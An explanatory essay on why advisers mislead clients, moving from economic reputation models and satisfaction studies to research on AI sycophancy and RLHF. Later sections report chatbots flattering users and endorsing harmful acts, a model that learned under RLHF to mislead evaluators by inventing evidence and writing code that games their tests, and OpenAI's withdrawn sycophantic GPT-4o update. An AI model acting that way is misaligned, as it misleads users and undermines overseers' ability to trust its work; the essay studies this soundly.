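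Once the mechanic has replaced seven engines, the next motorist knows that even an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, so she stays at home. Replacing a seventh engine would therefore end his business, and he will refuse to do it even when a car needs it. Motorists can predict this too, so nobody comes after six. The same reasoning applies after five, after four, and so on back to the first customer, so nobody will let the mechanic work on their car even though everyone is 99 per cent sure that he is honest.

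This version of the argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is honest. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but so rarely that his average gain per motorist still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified conditions under which the result holds. Customers must be able to stay away, and if they do, they must not see how the expert would have behaved. Any action that would make them want to come must sometimes look like the work of a bad expert, and the expert must be able to avoid that appearance by doing something worse for the customer. They think this could apply to doctors and stockbrokers, and to the International Monetary Fund when a government is deciding whether to ask it for help. For example, a surgeon who has recommended operations to her last ten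 patients might hesitate to recommend one to the eleventh, even if he plainly needs it.

Telling motorists whether earlier repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. Having some mechanics who would never do the wrong repair, whatever the effect on their reputation, does help, but only if there are enough of them. When both these incorruptible mechanics and crooks are very rare, the incorruptible ones must be many times more common than the crooks.

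Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can also be avoided if customers have long-run objectives. A taxi firm with fifty cars, for example, could risk paying for a few unnecessary engines to find out whether a mechanic is honest, because it would benefit from knowing. But a lasting relationship is not always enough. In the model in *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, a client repeatedly decides whether to keep using the same expert, and the expert's concern for his reputation can still be far too strong.

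### Looking clever and being agreeable

Some advisers care less about seeming honest than about seeming clever, and this distorts their advice differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, study an adviser who doesn't know how able he is and whose client judges him by comparing his advice with what happens. If the client assumed he was reporting honestly, he would usually gain by misreporting, even though his honest opinion is his best guess at the truth. In one natural case, he would move his advice towards what everyone already expects.

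Suppose that nine out of ten restaurants like this one fail. An able adviser's signal is right 90 per cent of the time and a poor adviser's 50 per cent, and Maya's adviser is equally likely to be either. A favourable signal raises the chance that the restaurant will succeed from 10 per cent to only about 21 per cent. If Maya takes his advice at face value, she will put the probability that he is able at 64 per cent if he proves right and 17 per cent if he proves wrong. After a favourable signal, he can therefore expect that probability to average about 26 per cent if he says "invest" and about 54 per cent if he says "don't". So he says "don't", and Maya never learns that this restaurant is about twice as likely to succeed as most like it. Wolitzky traces the basic idea to a 1990 paper by Scharfstein and Stein on why financial advisers follow the herd.

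Ottaviani and Sørensen also ask how much such an adviser can convey if he can say anything and his evidence can be of any strength. In their main model, he can convey at most which way the evidence points, not how strong it is. If he said "overwhelming evidence" whenever he had it, he would also want to say it when he didn't, and clients would stop believing the claim. The paper opens with an encyclopaedia's remark that economists predict the direction of events better than their size.

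An adviser who wants to seem clever and one who wants to seem unbiased might both tell Maya not to invest, but in other situations they would disagree. During a property boom, when everybody expects prices to rise and suspects estate agents of pushing sales, the first will say "buy" and the second will say "wait".

Canice Prendergast described another possibility in a 1993 paper on "yes men". If a supervisor has no objective way to measure a worker's performance, the worker tries to guess what the supervisor privately thinks. An adviser would do the same if Maya judged his forecast of the restaurant's takings against her own hunch. The actual takings can eventually correct an adviser who wants to seem clever, but not a yes man, because he is never judged by them.

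Advisers can pander even when they have no reputation to protect. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who wants a client to take up one of two projects, preferably the better one, while the client might prefer to do neither. Project one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 to each of them, and project two is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the adviser knows the actual values. Doing nothing is worth 5.25 to the client and 0 to the adviser.

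If the adviser always recommended the better project, the client would accept project one whenever he recommended it, because she would know it was worth 7. If he recommended project two, she would know only that it was worth 4 or 6, or 5 on average, and she would do nothing. So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser is tempted to recommend project one, because she will accept it. In equilibrium he does this in 40 per cent of such cases. She always accepts project one when he recommends it, and accepts project two a quarter of the time.

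Project one is worth 4 on average and project two is worth 5, so the adviser is pandering towards the project with the lower average value, which looks better when recommended. His pandering also does some good here. He sometimes holds back project two when it is worth only 4, which makes his recommendation of it more persuasive. Otherwise, the client would never accept project two. If doing nothing were worth more than 5.5 to her, no amount of pandering would persuade her, and she would ignore him.

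### Advisers in the laboratory

Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested several of these predictions on students at Indiana University. Each of the four sessions had ten "consultants" and ten "clients". In each round, a consultant knew which of two projects, A or B, was good and which was worthless, and recommended one. The client could choose either project or a third option, which was worth a random amount between $0 and $10 and earned the consultant nothing.

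Each session had four treatments of ten rounds each. In the first, consultants earned $8 whichever project the client chose, and the good project was worth $10 to the client. In the second, everyone knew that consultants earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In the third, half the consultants had the equal payments and half had the unequal ones, and clients didn't know which kind they had. In the fourth, consultants again earned $8 for either project, but B was worth only $5 to the client when it was good. The table gives the results for the last five rounds of each treatment. A recommendation of A counts as false if B was the good project.

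| Treatment | False A | False B | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Known bias towards A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Possible bias: biased consultants | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Possible bias: unbiased consultants | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| A worth more to clients | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

The unbiased consultants in the third treatment behaved much as Morris's theory predicts. They earned the same from both projects, but when A was the good one, they recommended B about half the time, because recommending A might have made them look biased. They did this more often in later rounds, as if they were learning that it helped them. In the last row, consultants pandered to clients. They had no reason of their own to prefer A, but recommended it because clients were more likely to want it.

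Clients were less shrewd. When they knew that a consultant earned more from A, they accepted only 45 per cent of recommendations of A, although the best rate would have been 68 per cent. When they merely suspected a bias, they accepted 72 per cent of recommendations of B, slightly above the best rate of 66 per cent. They seem to have trusted consultants with a known interest too little, and those who appeared to speak against their own interest slightly too much. Chung and Harbaugh say that they would need more data to be sure of the second point. The differences in lying that they predicted appeared in all four sessions, but four is a small number, and everyone went through the treatments in the same order.

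The experiment also leaves out an important part of Morris's story. Consultants met each client only once per treatment, and looking biased meant losing a sale immediately. The "unbiased" ones wanted the sale and didn't care which project the client chose, whereas Morris's good adviser wants what is best for the client. So the results show that people will mislead others to look impartial when they are paid to, but not that a well-meaning adviser would do so for his client's sake.

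Some evidence suggests that an honest adviser wouldn't mislead to look honest. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) varied whether people in a laboratory could see a long-run player's past choices, in a setting where reputation could help or harm that player. Reputation seldom did harm, though it also helped less than theory predicts. When players had to choose between protecting their reputation and acting on their concern for others, they usually acted on their concern for others. Perhaps a real mechanic would replace a customer's failing engine even if doing so might make him look dishonest.

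Other experiments show that people will give up money to avoid suspicion. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) reviews studies in which participants roll a die in private and receive the number they report in Swiss francs, except that a six pays nothing. Some liars report a four when a five would have paid more, probably because fewer liars report a four, so it arouses less suspicion. A 2022 study by Bašić and Quercia found that observers do trust people less if they report higher payoffs.

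### When reputation works

The pessimistic results depend on particular assumptions. Morris's adviser can only be biased in one direction, and Maya knows which. If biased advisers were equally likely to push her towards the restaurant or away from it, neither answer would look more suspicious than the other, and a good adviser could tell the truth. This works neatly only when there are two possible answers. If he could recommend investing any sum from none of her money to all of it, both extremes would look suspicious, and advisers would tend to recommend something in between.

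An adviser whose leanings are already known can also say things that others can't. Kartik and Van Weelden, in *Cheap Talk in Elections*, give the example of President Nixon, a well-known anti-communist who could open relations with China without seeming soft on communism. If Maya's adviser is known to dislike restaurants, she can take it seriously when he tells her to invest in one.

Morris also assumes that the adviser's evidence is uncertain and that he can't show it to anyone. If the evidence were always right, he could tell the truth safely, because Maya could treat any adviser who turned out to be wrong as biased. He could also tell the truth safely if he could prove afterwards what he had seen. He can do that with a clause in a lease, so he has no need to mislead her about it, but he can't do it with his impression that her brother will lose interest after a year. The model also leaves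 out contracts that reward accurate advice and advisers who dislike lying. An adviser who wants to tell the truth even when nobody will believe him is less likely to be drawn into the babble.

Reputation encourages honesty more when clients are unsure about advisers' ability as well as their motives. In *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017), a client can keep an adviser whose recommendation proves correct and replace one whose recommendation proves wrong. If advisers care enough about keeping the job, even the biased ones may tell the truth. But then the client can't tell which ones are biased, and may keep one who will mislead her later when he gains from it. *Good Lies* shows that a client with more important decisions ahead may be better off if biased advisers lie now and reveal their bias. A patient, for example, may even gain by dropping any doctor who recommends a treatment he would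 profit from. Unbiased doctors will then never recommend it, even when she needs it, but she may find one she can trust before she becomes seriously ill.

Wolitzky contrasts the honest mechanic, who can improve his reputation only by doing the wrong repair, with an older kind of model in which reputation makes people work harder. In Bengt Holmström's version from 1982, nobody knows how able a worker is, and employers judge by results, so the worker puts in extra effort to look able. Employers allow for this when they judge him, but they still benefit from the effort, at least until they have learnt how able he is and he has nothing left to prove. Similarly, when an adviser reads every page of the lease to impress Maya, the work that improves his reputation also helps her.

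How clients learn about quality also matters. In a 2013 model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky describes, firms invest in quality and customers learn about it only occasionally. If customers learn from conspicuous successes, firms with poor reputations invest and those with good reputations do not. If customers learn from conspicuous failures, well-regarded firms keep investing to protect their reputations, but a firm that has had such a failure stops permanently. Maya is more likely to hear about an adviser's scandals than his triumphs, so on this model she should expect more effort from one who still has a good reputation.

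Reputation affects real businesses. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed cars in general. The prospect of repeat business therefore gives a garage a good reason not to fail sound cars in order to sell repairs, but it also gives the garage a reason to pass cars that pollute, because their drivers want them to pass too.

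## Do people choose the advisers who serve them best?

In most models of reputation, clients draw the right conclusions from whatever they can observe. Real clients may not, and some may not be looking for the most useful adviser. To find out, researchers have to measure how much people like an adviser separately from how much the adviser helps them. A questionnaire is enough to measure liking, but the benefits of advice are harder to measure because they may take years to appear. People also usually choose their own advisers, so a good outcome may be due more to the client than to the advice.

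### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Universities often consider student ratings when deciding which lecturers to promote. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared such ratings with students' later results at the United States Air Force Academy, using the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The Academy assigns students to teachers at random in its compulsory courses, so popular teachers can't attract the ablest students. Everyone on a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam, and the mathematics teachers divide the marking by question, so they can't be generous to their own classes. Students also can't drop the subject after a bad start, because even humanities majors have to take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

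Carrell and West estimated how much each introductory calculus teacher raised students' marks in that course and in later courses that depend on it. Students gave better ratings to teachers who raised marks in the introductory course, but tended to give worse ratings to those who raised marks in later courses. One teacher ranked last for marks in later courses, but sixth for ratings and seventh for marks in the introductory course. Students of less experienced teachers without doctorates got better marks in the introductory course and worse marks in later ones.

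A likely explanation is that the teachers saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on its questions. A student who has practised the right questions gets a good mark and is grateful, and she may not discover what she missed until an engineering class the following year. It is reasonable for her to rate the teacher highly, because her mark is some of the best evidence she has about the teaching.

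This result is easy to exaggerate. *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, a blog post about the paper, describes the negative correlation between a teacher's effects on earlier and later marks as small. The stronger finding comes from calculus. In a 2008 version covering all subjects, Carrell and West said only that ratings predicted later achievement poorly. The students also rated their teachers but did not choose them. The result is still good evidence that students' satisfaction with a teacher can differ from how much they benefit, because random assignment rules out most rival explanations and later marks are a reasonable measure of whether somebody has learnt mathematics.

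### Satisfied patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined death, a more serious outcome than a bad mark in engineering, but patients were not assigned to doctors at random. The study used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. In answer to five questions, they reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care overall.

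Fenton and colleagues compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and previous use of medical care. In the following year, the most satisfied spent 8.8 per cent more on health care and had 12 per cent higher odds of going into hospital. Over an average of nearly four years, their risk of death was 26 per cent higher (plausible range 5 to 53 per cent). About 4 per cent of the patients died during the study, so if satisfaction caused the difference, it would account for roughly one extra death per hundred patients.

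Doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do them little good and occasionally hurt them. There is some evidence that doctors please patients by agreeing. Patients who get what they ask for tend to be more satisfied, and doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order scans for acute back pain.

But sick people may lean on their doctors more, and so rate them more warmly, without the doctors having done anything wrong. Fenton and colleagues pointed out that satisfied patients reported better health than dissatisfied ones. When they left out the patients in the worst health, the difference in the risk of death grew to 44 per cent. This weakens the objection, but researchers can't adjust for an illness that their survey doesn't record. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider proposed several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious in *Satisfied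 to Death* (2012). A forum post, *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, quotes the doctor Brenda Sirovich, who was troubled that the difference in deaths was so much larger than the difference in hospital stays. If unnecessary treatment were killing people, we would expect much more treatment.

I would put little weight on the deaths. The evidence is stronger that satisfaction is a poor measure of medical quality. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of care. Four of the five questions they used to measure satisfaction were about listening, explaining, respect and time, which patients can judge well but which have little to do with whether a prescription is right.

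### Sounding sure

When results are slow, people may judge advisers by how sure they sound. That would be sensible if advisers were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. When a well-calibrated adviser calls things 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them turn out to be true.

Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses who were more or less sure of their testimony. Confident witnesses seemed more credible until an error came to light. A witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than one who had admitted some doubt about it, and the doubtful witness could end up seeming more credible. So people do care about calibration once they can see it, and in this experiment they could see it because they were told about the mistake.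 The Academy's students had nobody to tell them about mistakes when they rated their teachers.

People can mistake a fluent answer for knowledge when nothing corrects it. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With access to that advice, people said "I don't know" 3 per cent of the time instead of 44 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Their accuracy fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent, while their confidence nearly doubled. Because of how the questions were picked, the figures show only how little people discount wrong advice, not how often AI gives it. A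 chatbot's manner also seems to matter. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was false.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with users or validating them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is when people ask AI for personal advice, and then tested how it affects them.

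For the first part, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o from OpenAI and others from Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of prompts. The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For each set, the researchers counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side.

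| Questions | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Disputes the writer had lost | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Harmful acts | no figure in the main results | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is probably an average of differences in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and the news site The Decoder reads those labels as percentage points, ranging from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. This must be right, because the chart labels the Reddit posts in the same way, and the human rate there was zero, so no rate could be 51 per cent higher. On general requests, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of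 39 per cent, which makes it more than twice as high. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead took the 49 to mean that a model is 49 per cent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view, which would put the models' rate on general requests at only about 58 per cent (39 × 1.49).

The correct reading makes the models look worse on everyday advice, but counting their neutral replies makes them look better on harmful acts. The typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of about one harmful act in ten rather than nearly half. Neutral replies may not protect people much, however, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read them as approval.

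They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, registering their plans in advance. In the first two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The second varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version took their side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

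The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
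| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who talked to the approving version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to put things right and 13 per cent more willing to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had talked to the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

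A warm tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute, so a sycophantic adviser can sway people without one. People who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", taking agreement as a sign that the adviser could be trusted.

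### A missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one, but didn't include a neutral one. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people smug and how much because the disapproving one made them contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Cheng and Lee, suggests that contrition accounts for some of it. The researchers built a neutral chatbot by adding a second step that removed any validating language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, so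 these results don't contradict theirs. In a longer experiment, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than people who used a challenging one, but not clearly surer than people who used the neutral one.

Another difficulty with the live chats is that nobody had established who was at fault. Presumably the sycophantic chatbot reassured some people who had behaved well, and the disapproving one talked some innocent people into apologising. The experiment shows that people move towards the verdict they hear and prefer the adviser who finds in their favour, but not which group ended up with the more accurate view of the quarrel. The forum's vote provides a standard for the imagined disputes, though it reflects the norms of a particular group of internet users. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers.

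An earlier framework by Cheng and others divided sycophancy into five behaviours, such as validating feelings and accepting the user's framing. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had checked whether people experience these behaviours as separate, or how much each contributes to an impression of sycophancy. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the experiments on disputes, because they depend on the simpler question of whether the adviser endorsed what the person did.

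### Three weeks of advice

The effect of a single conversation may wear off by the next morning, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group had no chatbot. The other groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot over 12 sessions, and the chatbot was sycophantic, neutral or challenging depending on the group. The researchers chose topics on which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical approval might do harm.

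People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those who used either of the other chatbots. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to their close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

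These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation each, and several other feared effects did not appear. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as those in the neutral group and were no less humble about their opinions. They also did not clearly come to think of themselves as better than average. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* does report that effect in experiments where people discussed political questions such as gun control, so it may depend on the topic or on what researchers compare the chatbot with.

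Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people choose between three kinds of chatbot. Each person had a short conversation with all three, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

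### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

That last detail suggests two reasons why people might choose an adviser who serves them less well. They may mistake him for the better one, like the people who called a sycophantic chatbot objective, or they may know that someone else would be more useful and prefer him anyway.

An experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), *Does AI encourage lax thinking…?*, looks more like the second. Lee (2026) describes it in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a problem in a relationship that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

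People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learnt more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. One likely reason is that developers rely on users' approval when training chatbots.

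Each participant met only one chatbot, so nobody in this experiment chose enjoyment over learning. But the people who felt they had learnt most were not the ones who most wanted to come back, so feeling they had learnt something was evidently not enough to make them like the adviser. Lee points out that not every conversation is for learning, and that a chatbot which starts by arguing with someone who has had a terrible day may be accurate but cruel. Someone who wants company for an evening can reasonably choose a chatbot that agrees with her, but she makes a mistake if she then treats its agreement as a second opinion.

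### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

All of these studies depend on the researchers' view of what is good for people, and some of those views are easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone would dispute that understanding calculus or staying alive is good for a person. It is less clear that being more willing to apologise is. Tonya, who had left an abusive partner and was tempted to go back, would have been badly served by an adviser who encouraged her to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues are also partly measuring a benefit to the other person in the quarrel, which may matter a great deal morally but not help the user. A woman who becomes less satisfied with her friends after three weeks with a chatbot may have lost something, or may have noticed that her friends don't listen. Hall and Hart measured how much people wrote and how much they felt they had learnt, neither of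 which shows that they made a better decision about the relationship.

The AI experiments are also short and rely mostly on what people say they will do. A rating of 5.3 for "I would use this again" doesn't commit anyone to doing so. Lee cites some evidence that people do act on such advice, from a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for counselling or their mental health, 17.8 per cent said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. But the survey didn't record whether the advice was good, or whether the chatbot had simply agreed with a decision they had already made.

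People also sometimes rate one option higher but choose another. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes research by Daryl Cameron, Joshua Wenger and others in which people rated an AI's expressions of empathy as better than those written by humans, and felt more heard and cared for when reading them. Given the choice, they still mostly preferred to receive empathy from a human.

### When people choose better

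In some of the same studies, some participants preferred the more useful adviser, or at least avoided a worse one. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to choose a chatbot, nearly half did not choose the sycophantic one. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so they seem to have wanted objectivity.

People also dislike flattery when they notice it. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. The readers' impressions of sycophancy had three parts: uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness (an obvious eagerness to please). Readers thought better of a chatbot that seemed excited and worse of one that seemed obsequious, while their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. The obsequiousness may have been easy to spot because it was aimed at another person.

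Doctors can refuse a patient's request and still keep the patient satisfied. Fenton and colleagues cite several studies in which patients who did not get the test or drug they asked for were still satisfied, because the doctor had dealt with the worry behind the request. This takes longer than writing a prescription, so a doctor with a full waiting room may find it hard to do.

Having something at stake also helps. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded people for correct answers and penalised them for wrong ones, people asked for the AI's misleading advice less often and followed it less when they had it. They got more answers right and were more willing to say they didn't know, though still much less willing than people who had no AI to ask. Maya has far more to lose from bad advice than anyone in those experiments, but she may not feel the consequences until she is eighty, whereas they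 were penalised immediately.

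## What does an AI system learn from its audience's approval?

Chatbots tend to agree with people partly because of how developers train them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no tendency to be helpful. Developers then adjust it towards answers people prefer, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

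### From comparisons to a trained system

1. People read two answers to the same question and say which is better.
2. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives any answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into predicted choices:

   P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point more than its rival wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points more wins 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the highest probability to the choices people actually made. The system then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

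Training on approval works well when people can judge an answer on the spot, such as by checking whether code runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works much less well for advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. The results of such advice arrive late and are hard to trace to a single reply, so training relies on the more plentiful evidence of what people liked at the time. Someone comparing two answers to Maya's question about the restaurant can see immediately which is kinder, but can't see which would leave her poor at eighty.

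Developers now also train AI systems on examples generated from written principles. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback still plays a central part, and most of it records short-term preferences.

### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose people's approval of an answer equals its benefit to them plus its appeal, meaning whatever else makes it pleasant to hear. A system answers Maya in one of three ways. The numbers are invented.

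| Answer | How often the system writes it | Benefit | Appeal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 70% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful, with the rent clause | 25% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Flattering | 5% | −2 | 8 | 6 |

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the system write n answers and show Maya the one with the highest score. A flattering answer wins if at least one of the n is flattering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise a careful answer wins, unless all n are vague.

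| Answers to choose from | Flattering answer wins | Average benefit | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 19% | 2.74 | 1.72 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.07 | 4.48 |
| 64 | 96% | −1.74 | 7.70 |

Selecting from four answers helps Maya because it mostly replaces vague answers with careful ones, but with 64 she would be better off with an answer picked at random. Average approval rises throughout, from 2.95 to 5.96, so a developer who measured only approval would see steady improvement. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself instead of picking from a list, but more training has a similar effect to choosing from more answers.

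All this depends on the flattering answer scoring higher than the careful one. If the flattering answer's appeal were 6, its approval would be only 4, and choosing from more answers would just make a careful one more likely to be chosen. So we need to know whether, and how often, people rank flattery above good advice.

### Looking for the source of sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

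In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a system on human feedback affects people's ability to spot its mistakes. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether the system had correctly answered reading questions or solved programming problems. After the training, the system convinced the judges more often but was no better at the tasks, so the judges accepted more wrong answers. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, it had begun, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own simple tests.

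More recent work suggests that human raters are only part of the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They examined three public collections of human comparisons. In one, made by paid workers, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In another, which drew on people in five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

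Some of the differences behind the average are large. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model could also learn to rank flattery first from comparisons that show only a weak average preference for it. If only one answer in twenty is flattering, for example, the comparisons will show hardly any overall preference for flattery, even if people favour it when it appears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons to test this.

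The researchers also tested whether written marking criteria could lead a model to agree inappropriately. Developers can replace human raters with a model that marks answers against such criteria, and criteria that sound kind may reward agreement. The researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, and had an AI write marking criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training under criteria for the 20 values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent under criteria that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, and values picked at random also raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

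The largest effect came from putting a paragraph describing the user before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A description of somebody else made little difference. The models gave worse answers when they had more information about the user, although Plato thought that a good speaker should know his listener's soul and fit his words to it. The researchers invented the users and designed the questions to invite agreement, so the result shows how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

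### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the example above, this would be like giving more weight to appeal.

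Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI favoured the users' judgment over the testers' and later said this was the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The trial's failure is easier to explain, because OpenAI asked people whether they liked the model, which was a poor way to detect that it was too ingratiating.

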